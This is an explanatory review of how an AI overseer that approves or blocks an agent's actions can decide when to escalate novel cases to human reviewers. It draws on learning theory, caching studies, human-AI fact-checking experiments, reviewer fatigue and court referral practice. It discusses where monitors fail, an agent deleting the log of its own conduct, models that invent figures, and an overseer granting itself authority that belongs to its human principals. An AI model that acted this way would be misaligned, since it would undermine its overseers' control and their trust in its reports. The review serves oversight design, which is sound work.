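The overseer should also answer the coverage question in a separate request. Delaunay found that asking two questions together changed 15% of one model's multiple-choice answers. A verdict of "allow" might similarly influence the overseer's answer about whether any ruling applies.

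To learn how best to weight these signals for detecting coverage gaps, a developer would need reviewers to record whether an existing ruling settled each case, as well as what the verdict should be. Bachar and colleagues trained their statistical model to predict whether a verdict was right. In that training, an overseer that allowed the credentials deletion because of P1 would count as a success if a human would also have allowed it, even if P1 did not settle the case.

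## What can be guaranteed for an overseer that asks about every unfamiliar case?

In theory, an overseer that asks a person about every unfamiliar case can do almost as well as that person while asking about a shrinking share of cases. Some proofs of this hold even if an adversary picks the cases, whereas calibrated thresholds fail when a new kind of case appears. The proofs assume that the person rules consistently and that similar cases can safely receive the same ruling. Existing measures of text similarity are far from satisfying the second assumption.

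### Being right or saying "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a learner that must either answer correctly or say "I don't know". The chance of even one wrong answer must stay below a small limit. The learner sees the right answer after each "I don't know", and the total number of these replies must also be limited.

The overseer can start with a list of every rule that might be the right one. If all the rules on the list agree about a new case, the overseer gives their answer. If they disagree, it says "I don't know", sees the correct answer and crosses off the rules that got it wrong. This removes at least one rule each time, so an overseer that starts with N rules says "I don't know" at most N − 1 times.

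The paper's example is a bar where one patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever they are there, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cy, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker.

1. Ann and Bob come in. Two of the six pairs predict a fight, so the learner says "I don't know". A fight breaks out, which means that Cy must be the peacemaker.
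2. Ann and Cy come in. Both remaining pairs predict peace, so the learner says "no fight", although it still doesn't know who the instigator is.
3. Ann comes in alone. The remaining pairs disagree, so the learner says "I don't know" once more, and the result identifies the instigator.

With ten patrons there are 90 pairs and so at most 89 such replies, even though 1,024 different groups could walk in.

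The precedent test resembles this method because it escalates when a human could rule either way without contradicting a precedent in the store. *Reliable prediction*, an essay on AI alignment, discusses using such a learner to predict people's answers when its predictions are reliable and collecting new answers when they aren't.

The guarantee holds only if the right rule is on the list. If the rules use only the six factors, the learner will treat the deletion of the agent's own log as a repeat of P1, just as the precedent test does.

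### The price of never being wrong

Suppose reviewers would block exactly one of the 64 combinations of factors, and the overseer doesn't know which. To be certain of never making a mistake, it may have to ask about 63 of them. If one mistake is acceptable, it never has to ask. It can allow every combination until it allows the forbidden one, and then it knows which one to block.

This adapts an example from Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum's *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*. They prove that for any list of N rules, allowing one mistake cuts the maximum number of "I don't know" replies from N − 1 to about √(2N). For a million rules, the maximum falls from 999,999 to about 1,400.

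That tradeoff is excellent if mistakes do little harm. But if the forbidden combination exposes the company's passwords, the one permitted mistake is enough to cause the leak the overseer was there to prevent.

### Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers learning when mistakes can be irreversible. Most learning algorithms try actions and observe the results, which is an unacceptable way to find out whether an action is disastrous. The agent in this paper can instead ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do in the present case.

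In each round, the agent's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Its overall chance is the product of these payoffs. A product is much less forgiving than an average. If an agent takes 1,000 actions that are each 99.9% safe, it has only a 37% chance of getting through all of them. The agent's regret is its shortfall against the mentor:

regret = mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe − agent's overall chance

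The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice one can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

To reuse an answer, it needs an assumption called local generalisation. Let π(x) be the mentor's action in case x, and let μ(x, y) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action y in case x. For any other case x′:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

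A ruling on one case can be reused for nearby cases, with an error at most proportional to the distance between the cases. If L is 0.5 and two cases are 0.02 apart, reusing one case's ruling for the other changes the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point.

The algorithm works as follows.

1. It starts with a finite list of policies that approximates every policy the mentor might be following, and gives them equal weight.
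2. When a case arrives, it picks a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and looks at the action that policy proposes.
3. Among the stored cases in which the mentor took that action, it finds the nearest one. If none lies within a set distance, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the case with the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
5. On a random share of rounds it asks the mentor anyway, however familiar the case looks, and reduces the weight of every policy that got the answer wrong.

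The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the harm each one can do. Plaut and colleagues prove that as the planned number of cases grows, the expected regret and the share of cases that need a question both go to zero. Regret here is the total extra risk over the whole run, not the average per case. A longer run needs a stricter distance limit, so whoever sets the limit has to account for the run's length.

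### When the mentor's policy is too complicated

The theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is not too rich. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases for which each possible pattern of rulings matches some policy in the class. For example, policies of the form "block any deletion above a certain size" have a VC dimension of 1, because some such policy allows the deletion of a given file and another blocks it, but with two files, no such policy allows the larger deletion and blocks the smaller one.

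A finite VC dimension is enough if the cases arrive with some randomness and aren't concentrated on a few points. If an adversary can choose each case exactly, the general theorem needs a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension. The file-size policies don't meet this condition when sizes can take any value, but a separate algorithm in the paper handles such policies.

Without some limit on the class, any algorithm that asks about a vanishing share of cases has a worst-case regret that approaches 1, meaning the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible cases into many small sections and sets the right action in each by a coin toss, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. With 1,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action adds at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster. But over a million cases,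 an agent that has asked in very few sections makes about half a million wrong guesses.

If reviewers' rulings follow no pattern, an overseer cannot learn to decide cases without asking the reviewers. Local generalisation doesn't solve this, because even small errors add up here.

### When one ruling changes the later cases

In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid disaster, and it is compared with the mentor on the same sequence of cases. But an overseer's rulings affect later cases. If the overseer lets an agent delete a key, every later task that needs the key will fail.

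*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that must also earn reward, is never reset after an error, and can enter situations from which it cannot recover. Regret is the difference between the total rewards of the mentor and the agent when each runs from the same starting point. An agent that ruins everything with its first action therefore accumulates regret for the rest of the run. Comparing the mentor and agent only in the situations the agent reaches would miss this, because once everything is ruined, no action does better than any other.

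The same basic algorithm works here too. Any algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also has a reward shortfall of at most:

(T + 1) × its regret in the catastrophe model

where T is the number of rounds. The proof splits the shortfall into the cost of ending up in worse situations than the mentor and the cost of acting worse in the situations the agent is in. Since the regret in the catastrophe model goes to zero, the average shortfall per round does as well. The total shortfall may still grow, which is a weaker promise than the one about catastrophe.

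### How quickly the questions fall off

The share of rounds in which the overseer asks a question can fall to zero extremely slowly, at a rate that depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a case. In the 2025 algorithm, the share of rounds with a random question is T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. Questions about unfamiliar cases add to this share.

| Dimensions | Share of random questions in a run of a million cases | Length of run at which the share is 10% |
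|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 6 | 37% | 10¹⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |
| 1,024 | 99.3% | 10²⁰⁵⁰ |

Text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, commonly have hundreds of dimensions or more. The theorem would still hold for an overseer that measured distance in 1,024 dimensions, but it would have no practical use.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Building the list of policies takes a lot of computation. The agent must also know the class of policies in advance and observe everything relevant about its situation, and it starts with no answers. Plaut and colleagues suggest that initial data could considerably reduce the number of questions, and an overseer with an existing case base would have such data.

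A short list of yes-or-no factors avoids the problem of dimensions. Six factors give only 64 possible descriptions, so an overseer that remembered every answer would need to ask at most 64 questions, if the descriptions captured everything that mattered.

### The mentor's answers as a case base

The parts of the theory correspond closely to those of an overseer with precedents.

| In the theory | For an overseer |
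|---|---|
| The mentor | The human reviewers |
| A stored case with the mentor's action | A precedent |
| Distance to the nearest case with the proposed action | How far the new case is from a supporting precedent |
| The distance limit | The test for novelty |
| L | How quickly a precedent becomes unreliable as cases differ |

But distance treats a difference the same way whichever side it favours. Suppose the distance between two cases is the number of factors on which they differ. The deletion in a test environment and the deletion that involves credentials each differ from P1 by one factor, so any limit that lets P1 cover the first also lets it cover the second. Yet the test environment only strengthens the case for allowing the deletion, while nobody has ruled on credentials.

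The algorithm also looks only for precedents that support the proposed action. If it proposes to allow a deletion and finds an "allow" ruling within the limit, it goes ahead even when a "block" ruling is closer. Local generalisation limits the damage in theory, but a cautious developer could have the overseer ask whenever both "allow" and "block" rulings are within the limit.

### What distance measures when the cases are texts

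Semantic caches give some idea of how well text distance works. They store a language model's past answers and reuse one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) note that "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription" score as highly similar but need different answers. They measured how often a cache reuses the wrong answer at different similarity thresholds. The error rates below, calculated from their figures, are the share of reused answers that were wrong.

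| Similarity required | Chatbot conversations: answers reused | Wrong | Search queries: answers reused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11% | 85.6% | 40% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 7% | 28.1% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 7% | 10.9% | 13% |

For conversations, raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the number of reused answers without making them any more reliable. A human check found that the true error rates are lower than the benchmarks' labels suggest. Even so, raising the threshold evidently can't replace a better measure of distance.

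*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains that a similarity threshold works only if valid matches score higher than invalid ones, and that an added condition can change the right answer while barely changing the score. For example, "delete the old backups" and "delete the old backups and the key file" would probably be rated as very similar.

A cache can also have a formal error limit. Xin and Abouelseoud tested one that learns a separate threshold for each stored answer, and it reused an answer for at most 3.6% of requests. For most stored answers, too few similar questions arrived to show that reuse was reliable. According to *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026), the limit depends on an assumed relationship between similarity and correctness, and on requests arriving independently from one unchanging source.

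Training helped more than tightening. Xin and Abouelseoud trained a small model on each dataset's own examples of right and wrong reuse, then used it to check borderline matches. At the same error rate, this raised the share of requests answered from the cache by up to 6.9 percentage points for conversations and 2.3 for search queries. Without the training, the same model did worse than plain similarity on search queries. On customer-support messages from several years, the share of reusable answers changed over time, and the training made results worse.

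A developer could likewise train an overseer's distance measure on reviewers' judgements about which precedents apply to a given case. That would probably improve the measure for familiar features, but not for new ones, which the distance check is meant to catch.

### When a small change reverses the ruling

Local generalisation seems to rule out sharp boundaries, and Plaut and colleagues discuss an example in their 2025 paper. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry much the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that treated size as a single number would violate local generalisation. They answer that a better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need that description, only a way to measure how far a new case is from the stored ones.

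The theorem holds under this assumption, but the assumption is hard to satisfy usefully. A command that deletes a production database may differ by one word from a command that deletes a test copy. Whoever builds the measure has to put these two far apart, which requires already knowing that the word matters. A measure that puts every two cases far apart always satisfies the assumption, but it makes every case unfamiliar, so the overseer asks every time. Plaut and colleagues compare the measure their algorithm needs to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains a major open problem.

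The 2024 paper proves that without the assumption, an agent that asks about a vanishing share of cases is almost certain to fail in the worst case, even if the mentor's policy is very simple and the cases arrive at random. In the proof, one small range of cases needs a different action from all the rest, any mistake is fatal, and the agent asks too few questions to find the range.

### When the reviewers are inconsistent or wrong

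The mentor in these theorems follows a fixed policy and gives the same answer to the same case every time, so a learner needs to ask only once. Reviewers are less consistent, and if they disagree at random, one answer is not enough. Li and colleagues calculate how many answers a learner needs to estimate a probability. Learning what share of reviewers would allow an action, to within 10 percentage points and with 95% confidence, takes up to 185 answers.

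Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, drops the assumption of consistency, so the right answers can be arbitrary. Some cases come from an ordinary stream and an adversary inserts the others. The learner may abstain on any case and is penalized for it only on the ordinary ones. With one choice of settings, both the needless abstentions and the extra mistakes grow roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, that is about 10,000 of each in a million cases.

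The extra mistakes are those beyond what the best single rule in the class would have made. If that rule disagrees with the reviewers in 5% of cases, the learner may disagree with them in slightly more than 5%. Montasser's result also counts every mistake equally, so it offers no protection against a single disastrous one. In the main version, the learner sees the right answer after every case, whereas an overseer sees a reviewer's answer only when it asks.

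A mentor can also be consistently wrong. Regret compares the agent with the mentor, so an agent that faithfully copies a careless reviewer has zero regret. Semantic caches have the same weakness. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache whose error limit bounds its disagreement with the language model it copies. Between 62% and 92% of the answers it reused were wrong, in line with the model's own accuracy. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) develops a method for learning to correct an expert's mistakes, but it requires someone to reveal the true outcome after every round, and many of an overseer's cases have no answer other than the reviewer's ruling.

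In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses of AI need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one, it may be better not to use AI in those cases.

### When there is nobody to ask

At night or under heavy load, an overseer may have no reviewer available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can only act or do nothing, where doing nothing is always safe and acting can be arbitrarily harmful. The algorithm acts only in cases close enough to those where its existing policy is known to work, and stops acting where results have shown harm. If the cases come from one fixed source, its average loss per case goes to zero, though again very slowly when cases have many dimensions.

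If every case is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can do this, and the best course is never to act. For an overseer, doing nothing means blocking. Blocking an unfamiliar action doesn't reveal whether it would have been harmless, so without a reviewer the overseer could keep blocking the same harmless action indefinitely.

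## How many cases should be escalated, and do people decide them better?

An overseer has to decide which cases are worth a human reviewer's time. That depends on how often the overseer and the reviewer would each be wrong, how serious a mistake would be, and what the review costs. In a large Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, people did better than the AI on items where the AI had low confidence, and worse on the rest.

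### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the overseer would be wrong about a case with probability e_O, and a reviewer with probability e_R. Let E be the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. If the overseer rules by itself, the expected cost is e_O × E. If it escalates, the expected cost is e_R × E + R, because the review takes time and the reviewer may still be wrong. Escalating is cheaper when:

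(e_O − e_R) × E > R

The term in brackets is the expected reduction in error. If the reviewer is more likely to be wrong than the overseer, the term is negative and escalation isn't worthwhile, however serious an error would be. E is usually much larger for allowing a dangerous action than for blocking a harmless one. R includes the reviewer's pay, the delay to the agent's work and the attention taken from other cases.

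If the reviewer is never wrong, this becomes Chow's rule, with R/E as the cost of declining. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that the resulting confidence threshold, 1 − R/E, is the only one that minimises expected cost when the model's confidence is accurate. If reviewers can be wrong, their chance of being right replaces the 1. For example, if an error costs as much as four reviews and reviewers are right 90% of the time, the threshold is 65% instead of 75%.

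This rule treats each case separately, but a ruling on a coverage gap also settles later cases. If a ruling on credentials decides twenty more deletions, and the reviewer's advantage is the same for each, one review brings 21 times the benefit. A gap that comes up often can therefore be worth escalating even when little depends on any single case.

### Fact-checking with people and an AI

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people improve on an AI judge when they take over the cases it is unsure about. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot was accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already supplied the correct labels.

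The AI judge split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the majority verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict. Agreement between runs was a fairly good guide to accuracy here but a poor one in the tests by Badshah and colleagues, perhaps because each run here did its own research.

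The researchers also recruited 475 people online, who rated the sentences without help. Each sentence got about 5.5 ratings, and the majority counted as the human verdict.

| Who decided | Correct, all 1,918 items |
|---|---|
| People alone | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the low-confidence items | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

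People decided the 280 items on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and people on 71.3%, a difference of 10.8 percentage points, so the reviews prevented about 30 errors. Under the rule, review is worthwhile if 0.108 × E > R, meaning that an error costs more than about nine times as much as a review.

The published figures imply that on the other 1,638 items the AI was right about 92% of the time and people about 82%. Escalating those items would have added errors as well as costs.

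The gain might be smaller on new items because the researchers chose the 62% threshold and measured the gain on the same items. A "review" here means several people's ratings, so an error would have to cost about 51 times as much as one person's rating.

### Show the evidence and hold back the verdict

Jain and colleagues then gave nine separate groups a different form of help each and compared them with a group that had none. Some groups saw only search results, while others also saw the AI's selected quotations, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. One group saw two AI-written arguments for opposite verdicts.

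Only search results with selected quotations clearly improved accuracy. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 items. The 45% figure is calculated from the others.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Those plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

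Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning helped people most when the AI was right, but it also led many of them to over-rely on it and repeat its mistakes. Showing only the verdict and a confidence score also made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, even though the score was low on these items and the page warned that the AI could be mistaken. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not remove the over-reliance.

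Other ways of showing uncertainty have had mixed effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. Highlighting the words the AI was unsure of made people agree with it more. Showing its uncertainty about each step of its reasoning made them less likely to check other sources. Neither reliably improved participants' answers.

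An overseer that escalates the credentials deletion should therefore send the command, the facts it has checked and the text of P1 and P2. It should leave out its own judgment, such as "probably fine, 60% confident", at least until the reviewer has given an opinion.

When several people rated each item with evidence, their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 items, 24 points better than the AI. Escalation would then be worthwhile even if an error cost only about four times as much as a review. But every form of help made raters slower, so each review cost more.

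### The benefit of help faded

In a later round, raters from the same pool were right on 74.1% of the 280 items without help, up from 67.3%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters everything the AI had produced, including its verdict and confidence, cut accuracy to 70.0%.

Giving people the low-confidence items and leaving the rest to the AI still worked. Overall accuracy was 90.3% when people worked unaided and 90.5% when they saw the evidence. It seems that people with practice no longer needed the evidence, but that their review was still needed. Better raters may also have been more likely to come back, which could partly explain why they did well without help.

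The 91.3% figure is also in some doubt because it came from a later round open to people who had already done the task, while the 89.3% came from the first round. Some of the two-point difference may be due to practice. The earlier test used separate groups, so it is better evidence that quotations help people who are new to the task.

### Moderation costs

In their moderation study, Bachar and colleagues based the cost of a review on the reviewer's time and pay, and the cost of an error on the customers a business might lose. By this measure, a review cost 64% as much as an error.

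At that price, even a perfect reviewer is worth consulting only if the verdict is more than 64% likely to be wrong. But the formula credits each caught error twice, which halves this threshold to 32%. It therefore favours escalating many verdicts that would be cheaper to accept at the stated prices.

If each caught error is counted once, the published totals imply that escalation saved money for only one of the seven models tested on English texts, GPT-4o mini, and roughly broke even for another, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Escalation would have paid for itself with all seven if an error had cost at least 2.3 times as much as a review, instead of about 1.6 times.

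That ratio is far below the nine in the fact-checking study, mainly because Bachar and colleagues assumed that reviewers are always right. If moderators make mistakes as often as the fact-checkers did, the true ratio is higher.

Relying on a single confidence signal can also cause many needless reviews. In the same study, with GPT-4o mini, the best single signal sent reviewers about 228 verdicts that were already right, compared with about 48 for the combination of signals.

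However, reducing the number of reviews can let more errors through. On short videos judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the combination cut reviews from 90 to 20, but the implied number of errors caught also fell, from about 24 to 7 out of 45.

### Models that ask when asking cannot help

A language model that decides when to ask for help may not follow any of these calculations. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A model could answer a question itself or consult an expert, and the prompt gave the expert's accuracy and the score penalty for consulting it. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer earned nothing, whether it came from the model or the expert.

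At the highest penalty, a model lost at least 1.5 points for consulting the expert. Even when the expert was right, the model scored −0.5 or less, so answering alone would have scored higher, even with a wrong answer. The models still asked for help on 20.8% to 94.1% of questions.

The models asked for help more often when they were less confident, but they mostly did not follow the rest of the rule. When asking carried no penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. These models were small or mid-sized and ran without extended reasoning. In a wider comparison of 46 models, including some from the GPT-6 family, 16 asked for help on clearly more than half of the questions when doing so guaranteed a loss.

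DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found large differences between models too. They gave eight models tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, along with a hint and its stated accuracy. They estimated the hint accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which are from the same family. For two other models it was above 100%, which means they would usually escalate even with a perfect hint.

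Telling the models that an error was four times as bad as an escalation helped most when they also had more room to reason. GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions about escalating rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Another model, trained on worked examples of the calculation, decided correctly almost 100% of the time, even on a task it had not trained on. But it took its chance of being right from the hint, and when the researchers removed the hint, it made up figures and its score fell to about 84%.

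A simpler solution is to let an ordinary program apply the rule. You et al. tried this with eight models that could consult a larger one, changing only which answer the system used. The program's choices scored 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own. The program did just as well using each model's average accuracy as it did using a confidence score for each question.

An overseer's developer could do the same, with separate penalties for errors involving categories such as credentials and temporary files. Demir's citation test also showed that the best policy depends on the relative penalties for errors and reviews. But the average accuracy would have to come from similar cases, and a new kind of case has none.

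### Reviewers have limited attention

The rule treats e_R as fixed, but each escalation can make the reviewer less reliable on the next one. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human accuracy as rising at first with practice, then falling as workload builds up. An escalation that looks worthwhile by itself may leave the reviewer with less attention for a more dangerous case later.

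*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated oversight of 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. The simulated reviewer was perfect for a set number of reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when everything is escalated |
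|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was less safe than escalating about two-thirds of the actions. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people, so the exact shares mean little.

Evidence from real reviewers is consistent with declining attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study did not measure its quality directly.

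People may also turn the questions off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either run it in a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A needless question therefore wastes a minute of the user's time and may also lead them to switch off useful questions.

If reviewers can give careful attention to only 20 cases a day, the developer should rank cases by (e_O − e_R) × E and send the top 20. Adding another case would then mean losing the benefit of reviewing the one it displaces. The overseer has to decide as cases arrive, so it would use a threshold and raise it when the queue gets long. Actions that cannot wait safely would stay blocked.

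### Cases with no known answer

The fact-checking, moderation and question-answering studies could calculate error rates because they had an answer key. For a novel case, nobody has yet decided the right answer, so a developer cannot calculate e_O or e_R this way.

Some new cases depend on a fact that nobody has checked, such as whether deleting a key will break a service. People may be no better than the AI at working that out, and a test or a search may be more useful than human review. Other cases depend on what people want to permit, such as whether an agent may delete its own log. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions of human preference.

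In an online exchange, a critic objected that people's answers vary with context and that people sometimes reject their own earlier answers on reflection. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues replied that "accuracy" might be the wrong word. They meant that people are the source of information about human values, even if it is hard to get from them. The critic also argued that a sufficiently capable AI could predict a committee's decision, so the committee would never need to meet. Bridgers and colleagues answered that someone would still have to check the predictions.

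The reply gives a good reason to ask people about values, but a hurried reviewer's first answer can still be wrong. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled only 45 safe. If real reviewers differ this much, the answer may depend on who gets the case, so it is important to settle who has the authority to decide.

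A developer can use the rule without knowing the error rates exactly. If leaking a key would cost as much as 1,000 reviews, a review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a leak by more than 0.1 percentage points. If losing a temporary file would cost as much as two reviews, a review would have to lower the chance of a loss by more than 50 percentage points. An overseer that knows only roughly how good its reviewers are can therefore escalate the case about the key and decide the one about the file itself.

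## Who should rule on a novel case, and how far should the ruling reach?

People can have a claim to decide a novel case because they are more likely than the overseer to get it right, or because they are entitled to set a standard where none exists. Only the first claim weakens as AI improves, though people can delegate some of their right to set standards. Whoever rules, the ruling should apply only to cases covered by the reasons they weighed.

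### Accuracy and authority

An overseer that needs to know whether deleting a key will break a service should use whichever source is most accurate, which may be a test script, because the answer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Whether an agent may delete the log of its own conduct is a question of authority, so there is no correct answer until someone with the right to decide has ruled.

Who has the right to rule on a novel case depends on what the case concerns. A user can accept the loss of their own files but not a risk to other people's data, so an overseer that sends every novel case to the user will sometimes ask someone who has no right to settle it. In other cases the law has already decided. If a court has ordered a company to keep certain records, neither the user nor the developer can authorise an agent to delete them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo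 and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules made by publicly accountable institutions have a legitimacy that company-written policies lack.

Even if the overseer could predict its reviewers' rulings 99% of the time, there would still be reasons to ask them. Unlike a prediction, a ruling commits the reviewer, who has to give a reason and answer for it, and other people can contest it. Predictions also come from past rulings, so an overseer that always acted on them would keep reviewers from seeing the cases that might change their minds.

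The opposing view is that constant asking defeats the purpose of having an AI. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) thinks ChatGPT's practice of checking with the user before any consequential action may be wise while such agents are new. But users can't always respond in time, Boeglin argues, and the practice won't be tenable if assistants are to be useful. One could add that a good prediction of what a reviewer would decide after an hour's thought may be better than the answer a tired reviewer gives in ten seconds.

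These are good arguments for delegation. The people entitled to decide can permit the overseer to act on its predictions when an action is reversible. They can then check a sample of the results and withdraw the permission if they don't like what they find. But an overseer that gave itself this permission because its predictions were good would be making a decision that belongs to those people.

### How courts pass questions on

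American federal courts often have to apply state law, but each state's supreme court has the final say on what that law means. Most states let federal courts send questions to their supreme court, a procedure called certification. *Certification Comes of Age* (2020) recounts a 1960 case in which a federal appeals court said it could not "make a confident guess" about how Florida's Supreme Court would read a statute. The US Supreme Court pointed out that Florida allowed the federal court to ask the state court.

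The trigger there was low confidence, but in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mckesson v. Doe* (2020), who had the authority to decide mattered more. A police officer sued a protest's organiser for negligence after an unknown person threw an object that injured him. A federal appeals court held that Louisiana law allowed the claim. The Supreme Court set that decision aside and said the appeals court should have asked Louisiana's Supreme Court first, because the question was new and the state's test required courts to weigh moral, social and economic factors. The answer might also have made it unnecessary to decide a difficult free speech question.

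In 2022 Louisiana's Supreme Court ruled that the organiser could owe such a duty. The federal judges had predicted this correctly, but the US Supreme Court was still right that they should not have decided the question themselves.

Certification is optional, however, and federal courts seldom use it. The Supreme Court noted that certification can prolong a dispute and add to its cost, and that federal judges are presumed competent to apply state law.

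The European Union has a stricter rule. A national court whose decisions nobody can appeal must refer questions about the meaning of EU law to the EU's Court of Justice, unless one of three exceptions applies. The exceptions come from the 1982 *CILFIT* judgment, and *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2021) restates them after a later case, *Consorzio Italian Management*. Each exception has a rough equivalent for an AI overseer.

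| A final court need not refer if | An overseer need not escalate if, for example |
|---|---|
| The question is irrelevant to the dispute | P2 already requires it to block the deletion, so the credentials make no difference |
| The Court of Justice has already interpreted the provision | P1 forces it to allow the deletion |
| The correct reading leaves no reasonable doubt | The user asks for an action and nothing at all counts against it |

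The last exception could easily turn into a test of the judge's own confidence. The 2021 judgment guards against this by requiring the national court to be convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to the final courts of other member states and to the Court of Justice. An overseer would likewise have to ask whether every reviewer would find the answer obvious. A record of past disagreements among reviewers would be better evidence of this than a poll of other language models, which tend to repeat one another's confident errors. The EU rule also requires courts to be especially careful when they know that others have read a provision differently.

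The duty falls on final courts because they are the last level at which a country can correct conflicting rulings, as Millet (2022) explains in *Cilfit Still Fits*. An overseer that allows an irreversible deletion is in a similar position, because an appeal would come too late. If it blocks the deletion, the user can still complain. This is a reason to apply the stricter European rule to irreversible actions and leave the overseer more discretion elsewhere.

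A final court that decides not to refer must also say which exception applies and why. Dutch law let the country's highest administrative court dismiss immigration appeals with only brief reasons, to save time for important cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *A national court or tribunal of last instance must always give reasons* (2026) made clear that even a court allowed to give brief reasons must explain specifically why it did not refer, though it may adopt a lower court's explanation. An overseer could likewise record why it did not escalate each case it keeps. An entry such as "P1 applies; same factors, nothing new" gives an auditor a claim to check, unlike a bare "allow".

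Millet describes an opinion in which Michal Bobek, then an adviser to the Court of Justice, found that national courts often ignored the *CILFIT* criteria and used their own, such as whether a question was seriously difficult. Bobek proposed that a final court should have to refer a question if it was a general one about the meaning of EU law, had more than one reasonable answer, and was not settled by existing case law, but the Court kept its old exceptions.

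Under Bobek's proposal, a judge would have to acknowledge doubt whenever either party put forward a plausible rival reading, regardless of what the judge felt. This is an advantage for an overseer, which could escalate whenever the user, or a second model told to argue the other side, produced a plausible case against its verdict. But Bobek would also have excused courts from referring questions that were unlikely to recur. That would be a mistake here, because an agent can do serious harm by leaking a company's master password even once.

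### Investigating a case or following the nearest one

Whoever rules on a case must also decide how much effort it deserves. Scott Baker and Claudio Mezzetti model this choice in *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (2012). Their court can spend resources investigating a new case or decide it by its similarity to earlier ones. They show that a rational court will sometimes apply precedent without investigating, that it may treat identical cases differently, and that the law may settle on an inefficient rule. Inconsistent rulings become less likely as the court learns.

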